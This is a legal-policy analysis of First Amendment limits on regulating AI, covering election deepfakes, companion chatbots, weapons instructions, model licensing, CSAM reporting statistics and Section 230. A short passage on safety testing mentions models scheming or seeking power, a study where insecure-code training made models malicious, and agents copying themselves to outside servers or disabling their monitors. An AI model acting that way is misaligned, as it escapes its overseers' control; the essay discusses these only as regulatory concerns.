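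In *Kohls v. Ellison*, decided on February 9, 2026, the Eighth Circuit declined to block Minnesota's election deepfake law and didn't decide whether it was constitutional. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* (2026) reproduces the main passages of the opinion. The court held that Kohls wasn't at risk under the law, because a video labeled as parody isn't a deepfake under the statute. Franson could sue, since she had shared the video without a label. But she had voted for the law in 2023 and then waited 16 months to challenge it, and the court refused her an injunction because of the delay. In March, the plaintiffs asked the full court to rehear the case, according to the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison*.

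The decision lets satirists protect themselves by labeling their work, but leaves people who repost it at risk. It also gives opponents of AI laws a strong reason to sue early. Delay later hurt xAI's challenge to the nudification ban in the trial court.

Another Eighth Circuit decision makes the deepfake law look vulnerable once a court reaches the merits. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Ellison*, Stras (2026) wrote for three judges about a Minnesota law, unrelated to AI, that prohibited knowingly false statements within 60 days of an election if the speaker intended to keep someone from voting. An advocacy group wanted to argue that felons on supervised release can't vote, although a state statute says they can. The court found no tradition of leaving false statements about voting unprotected, and it distinguished the law from fraud because the law didn't require anyone to rely on the statement.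 It then applied strict scrutiny and ordered a preliminary injunction, because Minnesota could use its contact details for every felon under supervision to tell them their rights, and because the law still let people falsely say that 16-year-olds may vote.

This is a problem for states because Mendez had suggested limiting a law like AB 2839 to provable falsehoods about matters such as the time and place of voting, and Minnesota's law failed even though it resembled that suggestion. But the group was arguing about the meaning of the state constitution, where fact and opinion are hard to separate. A cloned voice that tells voters the polls open a day later than they do expresses no opinion, and officials may have no time to correct it. A law limited to such lies would have a much better chance of surviving in court, especially if it required proof that the speaker knew the statement was false.

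### Companion chatbots and self-harm

Speech that encourages suicide may fall outside the unprotected categories even when a human rather than an AI produces it. In *State v. Melchert-Dinkel* (2014), Minnesota's highest court heard the case of a former nurse who had posed online as a suicidal woman and urged people to hang themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide. Suicide is not a crime in Minnesota, so the speech was not integral to a crime, and the ban could also cover general arguments for a right to die. The court upheld a separate ban on assisting suicide because it covered only speech that helped a particular person commit suicide.

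Families have made similar allegations about companion chatbots, which simulate a friend or lover. A complaint involving Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old in Colorado, quotes "hypersexual conversations" with chatbots, according to Mei. The family of a New York girl alleges that she attempted suicide after her parents tried to cut off her access to Character.AI.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, regulates the companies that run these chatbots. An operator must tell users that they are talking to software if a reasonable person might think otherwise. It must also maintain and publish a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm and for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.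 It must also take reasonable steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

The notices are the easiest part to defend. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down notices that California had imposed on pregnancy centers, but said it was not questioning factual, uncontroversial disclosures about commercial products. A notice that a chatbot isn't human is factual and hardly controversial. The protocol is more open to challenge because it depends on what the conversation is about. A broad reading would keep a chatbot from discussing *Romeo and Juliet* or a user's grief over a brother's suicide. A court could avoid that problem by reading the law to require a sensible procedure and a referral rather than a ban on the whole subject.

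Congress has considered stricter measures, including the GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025. It would require age checks and bar minors from companion chatbots. *Ginsberg* and *Paxton* could support the part aimed at sexual conversations with minors. But a complete ban would also stop a 15-year-old from practicing Spanish with a fictional character, and in *Brown* the Supreme Court rejected any general power to decide which ideas children may encounter.

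Product liability offers a different way to regulate design. In many states, a product is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a high-speed car crash sued Snap, alleging that a Snapchat feature that displayed the user's speed encouraged reckless driving. The Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't bar the claim, because the claim concerned how Snap had built the app and not what anyone had posted. Similarly, the judge in *Garcia* allowed claims about defects in the Character.AI app but not about the ideas it expressed. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would establish product liability for AI systems under federal law.

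One way to find that line is to ask whether an inspector could detect the defect without reading the conversation. The inspector could detect a missing age check, a missing session limit, or notifications sent at 2 a.m. to bring a child back. But a claim that the chatbot should not have said "please don't leave me" depends on the conversation itself. A jury may find that sentence cruelly manipulative, but the plaintiff would be seeking liability for words, and the company could raise a First Amendment defense.

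Legislatures can also regulate design directly. The California children's code that the Ninth Circuit considered in March 2026 covers privacy settings, data use, location tracking and interface design. Cooley's *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2026) notes that the ruling lets several of the code's duties take effect while the lawsuit continues. A chatbot can comply with all of these rules, including time limits and notice requirements, and still give a suicidal child terrible advice.

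### Instructions for weapons of mass harm

Suppose an anonymous user asks a chatbot how to make a weapon that could kill thousands, and the chatbot gives a usable answer. The answer doesn't call for an attack, and no one at the provider knows the user or wants an attack, so it is probably neither incitement nor aiding a crime. Congress faced the same difficulty with bomb manuals, and in 1999 it passed a law, 18 U.S.C. § 842(p), that forbids teaching people to make explosives or weapons of mass destruction, but only if the teacher intends the information to further a violent federal crime or knows that the particular student plans one. A provider answering a stranger would rarely meet either condition.

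The *Alvarez* plurality's list of unprotected speech includes speech that presents "some grave and imminent threat the government has the power to prevent", which might fill this gap. The plurality cited *Near*, which gave the example of troopships in wartime, but added that such a restriction is "most difficult to sustain". It cited the 1971 Pentagon Papers case, in which the Court let newspapers print a secret history of the Vietnam War. Justice Potter Stewart wrote in that case that the government had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

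In *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), a federal judge found that this standard was met and blocked a magazine article about how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court reviewed the order. An AI provider's answer to an unknown user will rarely be as clear a case. The threat may be grave, but nobody can say it is imminent when the user might be a novelist or might need years to act on the answer.

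Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, think a narrow restriction could instead survive strict scrutiny. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. Mark and Scher rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid Americans from training two designated terrorist groups to resolve disputes peacefully. The Court allowed Congress to ban the training as material support for terrorism, without proof that either group was about to attack the United States. They infer that the government need not wait for an imminent attack before restricting dangerous models.

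*Holder* helps on that point, but its facts were much more favorable to the government. The trainers knew whom they would be helping, and the law left people free to say the same things independently of the groups. A ban on chatbot answers would apply to every user, most of them harmless.

The government would therefore need to keep the ban narrow. It could ban only detailed help that substantially improves a person's ability to cause mass deaths, and exempt verified researchers. Mark and Scher suggest modeling the legal definitions on the risk thresholds that OpenAI and Anthropic have already published. Opponents would point out that libraries would still have chemistry and biology textbooks, so the law would leave much of the danger in place. The government could reply that a model, unlike a textbook, can diagnose a user's failed attempt and suggest what to try next. It would need evidence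 that models provide such help beyond what a determined person can find elsewhere.

Any filter would also refuse some lawful questions, as Salib's example of rat poison illustrates. The Supreme Court held in *Williams-Yulee v. Florida Bar* (2015) that a narrowly tailored law need not be perfectly tailored. If the government had that evidence, a judge would probably accept some wrongly refused chemistry questions to prevent thousands of deaths, but might not accept them to prevent someone from making a small explosive, since instructions for small explosives have been in print for decades.

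### Rules on the model instead of its answers

A government might avoid arguing about individual answers by regulating the model itself. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train a model but not its weights, the numbers that training produces. Engineers write algorithms in programming languages and discuss them with one another. Nobody reads trillions of weights to learn an idea, so Mark and Scher compare weights to object code, the form of a program that only a machine reads. Their main precedent, the 1999 cryptography case *Bernstein*, is weak support because the Ninth Circuit withdrew its opinion to rehear the case and never issued another.

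Their conclusion about weights may also settle less than it seems to. If models are like a newspaper's ink and paper, as Barthold argues, a state that licensed weights according to what they might produce would still have to satisfy the First Amendment. Mark and Scher accept that courts may treat a license to release a model as a prior restraint, but they think the license would be valid with clear standards and the *Freedman* safeguards.

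The required safety tests would raise different legal questions depending on what they measured. Mark and Scher regard scheming and power-seeking as conduct, so a rule against them might be content-neutral and face only intermediate scrutiny. A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon depends on content and would probably face strict scrutiny. They admit that the line between conduct and speech is blurry because current models act mostly by producing text. Training a model to pass a government test might also have unintended effects, such as shifting its answers about politics. In one experiment they cite, models trained to write insecure computer code became malicious in unrelated conversations.

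The distinction still seems useful for AI agents. A rule could forbid an agent to copy itself to another company's servers or to disable the software that monitors it. Such a rule would not keep any ideas from readers, so a provider would seem to have no free speech claim against it, even though the agent carries out these actions by writing commands.

A federal licensing agency would also need a new statute. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), courts have required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher find no existing agency with that authority over AI models in general. Even with a statute, ordinary rulemaking is slow. By their figures, two White House reviews of up to 90 days each and a comment period of 30 to 60 days could take about eight months, not counting the time needed to draft the rule and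 answer the comments. They recommend that Congress exempt the agency from some of these steps, though this would give companies less chance to object.

States can pass their own statutes unless federal law preempts them. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. A year later he signed SB 53, which relies mainly on disclosure. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report on each new frontier model when they release it. All developers of such models, whatever their revenue, must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death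 or serious injury. The largest developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Companies could object that SB 53 compels them to speak. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated content such as hate speech and disinformation. Because the reports weren't advertising, the court applied strict scrutiny, and it held that the law was probably unconstitutional. An AI developer could argue that its opinion on whether AI might cause a catastrophe is at least as controversial as a social media company's definition of hate speech.

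SB 53 requires more factual disclosures, though. They mostly cover how a company tests and secures its own product, and a developer can comply without taking a political position. The incident reports look safest because they go to state officials and resemble accident reports in other industries. The published plans are more vulnerable because the law makes a company explain to the public how it judges a disputed risk. Several leading developers already publish such plans, so the burden is small, but a state can't require speech merely because some companies already volunteer it.

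Rules that require labels on AI-generated media are harder to justify. FIRE objected to a Washington bill that would have required hidden markers in nearly all AI-generated images, audio and video, whether or not anyone was likely to be deceived. It also argued that such rules could help deceivers, because people would learn to trust unmarked pictures and a swindler could use a foreign tool that adds no marker. That is a serious practical objection, although a marker that only software can detect interferes with a satirist's message much less than California's full-screen disclaimer did.

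### Is the gap a defect?

Mei sees these gaps as evidence that free speech law is breaking down. Mei argues that courts once protected the circulation of information among citizens, but since the 1970s have increasingly protected the editorial choices of whoever controls the channel. Mei says this lets companies use the First Amendment to defeat laws that protect children and elections, turning it into a "generalized veto on governance itself". Mei thinks current doctrine leaves many victims with little besides private lawsuits, and calls for a new theory that accounts for automated speech and concentrated corporate power.

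FIRE, which wants officials to rely on existing law, thinks the doctrine is working as it should. A general exception for misinformation would be easy to use against dissent. On this view, the government usually should not ban a harmful output that fits no category.

The California deepfake law supports FIRE's reading. The governor denounced a joke about a politician in his own party, then signed a law that would have let any viewer sue over such jokes. Mei's own article also gives reason for caution. It opens with the current administration's attempts to punish disfavored speech, including by excluding the Associated Press from events for not using the government's preferred place names. The same officials would enforce any new category of harmful political falsehood.

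Mei has a stronger case on companion chatbots and weapons. Fraud and defamation law doesn't help a child whom a chatbot has encouraged to hurt herself, and prosecuting a mass killer afterward is a poor substitute for keeping the instructions from him. But neither problem clearly requires a new category of unprotected speech. Much of the danger of a companion chatbot comes from features that a state can regulate without judging what it says, and the case for withholding weapons instructions is among the few that could satisfy strict scrutiny. A new category would let the government restrict those instructions without proving that case, which is a good reason for courts to reject it.

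## Is prosecuting offenders enough?

FIRE's advice to enforce existing laws before writing new ones works only if prosecutors can find enough offenders. Whether they can is mostly a question of fact, but the best-known figures on AI-generated abuse are poor evidence about it, and the figures on fraud are even weaker.

### The two positions

Supporters of relying on prosecution argue that a threat or a fraud is the same crime whatever tool the offender used. FIRE adds that laws written for one technology go out of date quickly and confuse people about what was already illegal. It cites a failed North Dakota bill, HB 1320, that would have made it a misdemeanor to produce or even possess a deepfake of someone without that person's consent, whether or not it harmed anyone. FIRE compared this to forbidding an artist to paint a busy park without asking everyone in it. At the Congressional Internet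 Caucus Academy panel, Corbin Barthold of NetChoice stressed users' rights as listeners. Calvert, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, relies on *Brown*. Their position can hold even if prosecutors don't catch everyone, because it requires only that new powers would burden lawful users more than they would help enforcement.

The Minnesota Attorney General's Office argues that prosecuting offenders isn't enough because the state often can't identify or reach them. In its brief in the xAI case, the office says that Grok Imagine is free, takes no skill and can be used from outside the United States, so offenders may be anywhere, while one change to the tool affects all of them. Child-safety groups agree. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organization that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed, wants laws requiring companies to build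 AI systems that can't be used to make such images, according to the bdnews24 article *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

Some offenders are children. Molly Kelly, one of the women who testified for Minnesota's bill, told legislators that a 12-year-old could photograph a classmate and make a fake nude while walking between classes. Minnesota also cited reports from several states of boys passing such pictures around at school. Schools and police can often identify these boys, but a criminal record is a harsh remedy for a 13-year-old, and it comes after classmates have seen the picture.

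The Electronic Privacy Information Center supports part of this position, though its support does not depend on prosecution having failed. It welcomed Florida's suit against OpenAI, and Megan Iorio told the September panel that one difficulty is how the government can step in to protect people from harm.

Minnesota's leading example supports the state's case less than it seems to. The three women who testified knew who had made the pictures, but CNBC reported in 2025 that he had apparently committed no crime, because the women were adults and he had not distributed the images. Prosecutors had a suspect but no law against making such pictures, and SF 5271, a bill against making them, would fill that gap.

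### What the national count includes

NCMEC, which runs the CyberTipline, publishes the most quoted figures. In July 2025 the *New York Times* reported that NCMEC had received 485,000 AI-related reports in six months, compared with 67,000 in all of 2024. The newspaper said in its headline that AI-generated abuse images were flooding the internet.

About 380,000 of those reports came from Amazon, and none of them concerned AI-generated images. Amazon had been scanning its AI training data and reporting matches with a list of known abuse images. Bloomberg uncovered this in January 2026, and Pfefferkorn then calculated in *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics* that at least 78 percent of the half-year total involved no AI-generated material. The reporting form had a single checkbox labeled "Generative AI", which companies ticked whether they were reporting a picture made by a model,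 an old photograph in a training set or a user's text prompt.

Many of Amazon's matches may not have been abuse images. The company said it had deliberately set its scanner to flag too much, which produced "a high percentage of false positives", according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material* (2026). NCMEC couldn't check the matches because the reports included neither the files nor their digital fingerprints. The law gives companies little reason to improve their reports because it doesn't require useful detail, as Shehan (2026) told a Senate subcommittee on behalf of NCMEC in *Testimony of Staca Shehan*.

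Minnesota's lawyers repeated the mistaken reading after it had been corrected. In August 2026 they told the court that by June 2025 NCMEC had received more than 440,000 reports of child pornography "created with generative AI". Most of those reports must have come from Amazon.

NCMEC has since broken down its full-year figures. It received 21.3 million reports in 2025, and about 1.5 million had some connection to AI. The table follows the categories in NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*. The rows add up to slightly less than 1.5 million, probably because of rounding.

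| What the report concerned | Reports in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Suspected CSAM in Amazon's training data | 1,100,000 |
| CSAM in other companies' training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 |
| Users trying to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000 |
| Users putting a CSAM file through an AI tool, with no prompt in the report | 145,000 |
| Other uses, such as sexual chats | 3,000 |
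| AI involved, but unclear how | 133,000 |

About 182,000 reports, roughly an eighth of the headline figure, therefore describe offenders who had, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images, as NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* also says. In most, a user gave an existing abuse file to an AI tool, which is a serious crime whether or not the tool produced anything. Only about 7,000 reports plainly describe people generating or possessing AI images.

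The count also misses some material. Between 2023 and the end of 2025, NCMEC's staff labeled more than 158,000 reported images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent them had labeled just over 11,000. The report totals exaggerate the number of AI images reported, and the companies' labels greatly understate it. NCMEC has also identified more than 275 victims. Their cases are much stronger evidence of harm than the report totals, because each involves an identified child.

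No comparable national count for 2026 had appeared by early December. In June, Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia asked NCMEC what it means for a report to have a "generative AI nexus". He also asked for yearly figures through the first quarter of 2026, including how many of the reports sent to Georgia police were "actionable" (Ossoff, 2026).

### Counts of the images themselves

The IWF counts individual images rather than reports, and its analysts decide whether each one is illegal under British law. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) reports that they assessed 6,310 AI-generated images as illegal in the first half of 2026, against 4,512 in all of 2025. AI-generated videos increased far more sharply a year earlier, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Analysts put 65 percent of those videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of the other criminal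 videos they saw, according to the IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high*.

Because a person has examined every image, these numbers are much more reliable than those based on a checkbox. But they cover only what the analysts found or received, not all the material that exists. Searching in new places may explain part of any rise, but it could hardly explain the whole jump in videos. British law also covers realistic pictures of invented children, some of which would be illegal in the United States only if they were obscene.

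British children are reporting more fakes of themselves too. A service that helps under-18s remove sexual images received 420 reports of faked or altered pictures in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to IWF's *Hundreds of kids say their images have been turned into AI-abuse*. The children themselves judged that the pictures were fake, and the figure includes pictures edited without AI.

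The largest number in the debate comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. In a January 2026 study, it estimated that the chatbot Grok had made 3 million photorealistic sexualized images in 11 days, or about 190 a minute, including 23,000 of children. Minnesota repeats the estimate in its brief. The group took a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok had produced on the social network X, classified about 65 percent of the sample as sexualized and scaled the result up.

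A random sample of that size is easily large enough to support the 3 million figure. The estimate for children is rougher because it implies only about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone could move the total by a fifth in either direction. The definition of "sexualized" is a bigger limitation, since it included people in underwear or swimwear. The researchers also didn't see the prompts, so they couldn't tell how many pictures showed real people who had not consented. The study is good evidence that one popular tool can produce millions of such images within days, but many of them probably fit no unprotected category, so the total is not a count of crimes.

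### From a report to an arrest

xAI has published figures that come closer to testing whether prosecution works. In its complaint against Minnesota, as the state's brief summarizes it, the company says that in 2026 it had suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to NCMEC, and that there had been 244 arrests. That is about one arrest for every 290 reports, or for every 205 suspended accounts.

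Neither ratio is a true success rate. One person can open several accounts and cause dozens of reports, and an arrest may follow a report by many months. xAI may have suspended some accounts for conduct that wasn't criminal. The brief also doesn't say how many of the arrested people were convicted. Even with generous allowances for all this, by the time xAI sued, the police had evidently reached only a small share of the people it had caught. But 244 arrests connected with one company's product in about seven months is substantial, and the arrests show that account records can lead to real suspects.

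Geography explains part of the gap. In 2025, 77 percent of reports to NCMEC involved uploads from outside the United States, 9 percent from inside it, and 14 percent from unknown locations. American prosecutors usually can't charge foreign offenders, though they may still be prosecuted elsewhere because NCMEC passes reports to police in 170 countries and territories. These percentages cover every kind of child exploitation report, and it's unknown whether AI cases follow the same pattern.

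Poor reporting explains another part. NCMEC named 12 companies, including xAI, Character Technologies and Amazon's AI service, that made at least 100 reports in 2025 and in more than half of them didn't include enough information to locate the offense. NCMEC says xAI and Amazon improved considerably in early 2026. An offender can therefore be "unknown" because the company that knew his address didn't pass it on. A rule about what reports must contain could fix that without restricting any output.

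Companies sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023, the year before Congress made such reports mandatory, and 105,877 in 2025, according to Shehan. The increase suggests that prosecutors had been missing many leads and that prosecution depends partly on the duties legislators impose on companies, though it is weak evidence of how much trafficking there was.

Police capacity is also limited. More than 2 million of the 2025 reports were linked to the United States. The main network of American police units for online crimes against children conducted about 203,000 investigations and made about 12,600 arrests in fiscal year 2024, and federal courts sentence roughly 1,400 people a year for child pornography offenses. Many reports concern the same viral images, so it would make no sense to investigate each one fully. But police still have to choose among cases, and a large increase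 in poor reports would make choosing harder.

None of those totals counts AI cases separately, and there seems to be no national count of AI-related prosecutions or convictions. The Justice Department announces individual cases, such as the Missouri conviction over obscene images depicting celebrities as minors, but announced successes can't show how many investigations failed.

### Fraud losses and recoveries

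The evidence on AI fraud is weaker. Victims reported losses of nearly $21 billion to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025. The approximately 22,000 complaints that mentioned AI accounted for nearly $900 million of those losses, or about 4 percent.

That figure depends on victims recognizing that AI was used. Someone who hears a cloned voice may realize it afterward, but nobody can reliably tell that a chatbot polished a scammer's emails, so the true share could be much higher. Other victims may blame AI for a scam that didn't use it. Even an accurate total wouldn't show how much of the money scammers would have stolen without AI.

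The nearest figures for recoveries cover fraud in general and don't separate out AI fraud. In 2024, an FBI team that asks banks to stop suspicious transfers tried to block about $848 million and froze about $562 million of it. Two-thirds is a good result for the cases the team took on, but victims reported $16.6 billion in losses that year, and frozen money doesn't always return to its owner.

Prosecutors can sometimes seize a swindler's money even when they can't arrest him. In October 2025 the Justice Department moved to confiscate about $15 billion in bitcoin from Chen Zhi, the head of a Cambodian conglomerate, whom it accused of running forced-labor scam compounds. He was still at large. Cases of that size are very rare, though, and most victims of fraud from abroad probably never see the offender tried.

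Prosecution recovers only a small part of what people lose to online fraud. Regulating AI models wouldn't necessarily do better, because a model can't easily refuse to write a thief's email and still write a bank's genuine one. Faster freezes at banks might save more money without restricting what anyone writes.

### Who can be reached

A user of a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's computers, leaves an account, a payment record and a prompt history. The provider can suspend the user, report him, give his records to the police under a warrant, or change the model for everyone at once. Sometimes it is unclear which company should take these steps. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out at the September panel that one firm may build a chatbot, another may offer it to the public and a third may supply its safety policies.

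A downloadable model removes most of these controls. Its publisher posts the weights online, and anyone with a good enough computer can run a copy in private. The publisher can't see the prompts, suspend users or recall the copies.

Steven Anderegg allegedly used such a model and added software that let it draw genitals, according to the opinion on Law.co. Neither a filter on a hosted service such as Grok nor a removal request would have affected him. If he had sent the pictures to no one, Meta would have had nothing to report, and he would probably have gone undetected.

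A model's publisher has most of its influence before release. It can leave explicit pictures out of the training data, as Stability AI did for a later version of Stable Diffusion, but many users preferred the older version and kept using it. In 2024 the company Runway deleted a popular early version from the main site that hosted it, but other people's copies stayed in circulation. Users can also train a cleaned model further on pictures they choose.

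Britain makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to adapt or distribute an AI model designed to generate child abuse images. An American version that required proof of that purpose would resemble the rule in *Grokster* and would not apply to publishers of general models. It could cover people who sell or share specialized add-ons, who are far fewer than the users and often advertise what they offer. It wouldn't help against someone who makes his own add-on and doesn't share it.

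Websites that distribute models and add-ons are easier to reach than users or the original publishers. In May 2025 Civitai, a large site for sharing image models, banned models of real people after pressure from payment companies. The ban probably stopped more casual users than a few prosecutions would have. It also removed models that people had used for lawful satire, and no court reviewed the decision.

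Downloadable models weaken both positions. Prosecutors have trouble finding people who use these models privately, and rules on hosted services may push the most determined offenders toward them. The case for regulating hosted tools is therefore strongest for impulsive offenders, such as a schoolboy with a phone, because many of them wouldn't bother to set up a model at home.

### Does Section 230 protect providers?

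Section 230, which defeated Texas's filter rule and one of California's deepfake laws, protects an online service from liability only for information that someone else provided. A service loses that protection if it is even partly responsible for creating or developing the information.

Section 230 therefore probably doesn't protect a chatbot's provider for text that its own system composed. Justice Neil Gorsuch similarly remarked during a 2023 Supreme Court argument that AI goes beyond selecting and arranging other people's content, though he was thinking aloud rather than deciding a case. The two legislators who wrote the law, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have also said that it doesn't cover what generative AI produces.

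In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), the Ninth Circuit held that a website loses protection if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, but keeps it if it merely offers neutral tools. A provider could argue that its model is a neutral tool and that the user supplied the unlawful part. This argument is most plausible when a model quotes a web page word for word or corrects the spelling of a user's threat. It is much less plausible when a user uploads an ordinary photograph and the model adds the nudity, because the nudity is what makes the image unlawful. Appeals courts have not yet settled the question.

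Section 230 can't block a federal prosecution. Congress wrote that the statute has no effect on federal criminal law and specifically named the laws on obscenity and the sexual exploitation of children. Federal prosecutors could charge a provider that knowingly distributed CSAM even if a court decided that every output was the user's own content. They would still have to prove what people at the company knew, which is usually the hardest part.

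States and victims have no such exemption. Section 230 overrides state laws that conflict with it, including criminal ones, and courts have generally held that the exception for federal criminal law doesn't cover private lawsuits. If Section 230 protected AI outputs, states could still prosecute users, who are always responsible for what they write themselves, but many state claims against providers would fail. Much of the regulation-first program depends on those claims.

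### What evidence would decide it

The case for relying on prosecution would become much stronger if better reports led to many more arrests. xAI's improved reports in 2026 offer a natural test of this. If police identify most of the American offenders named in complete reports, then the main problem was missing information, and Congress can require that information without limiting what a model may produce. Evidence that filters on hosted models simply move offenders to downloadable ones, or that they refuse many lawful requests, would also strengthen the case.

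Regulators would have the better case if a few hosted tools produced most of the pictures, and if the number of victims fell when one of those tools changed and didn't rise again elsewhere. Events in Minnesota may have created an accidental test of the second condition. xAI switched off nudification for users in the state on August 1, and the Eighth Circuit suspended the law on October 2. Researchers could compare reports of fake nudes from Minnesota schools during those two months with reports from neighboring states. The comparison would detect only a large effect, because the period was short, schools were closed for part of it, and other apps kept working.

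xAI could answer another question from its own records. A random sample of the image edits it refused in Minnesota after the law took effect would show how many were lawful. NCMEC could help too. If it published answers to Ossoff's questions for every state, the public would know for the first time how many AI-related reports gave the police enough information to act on.
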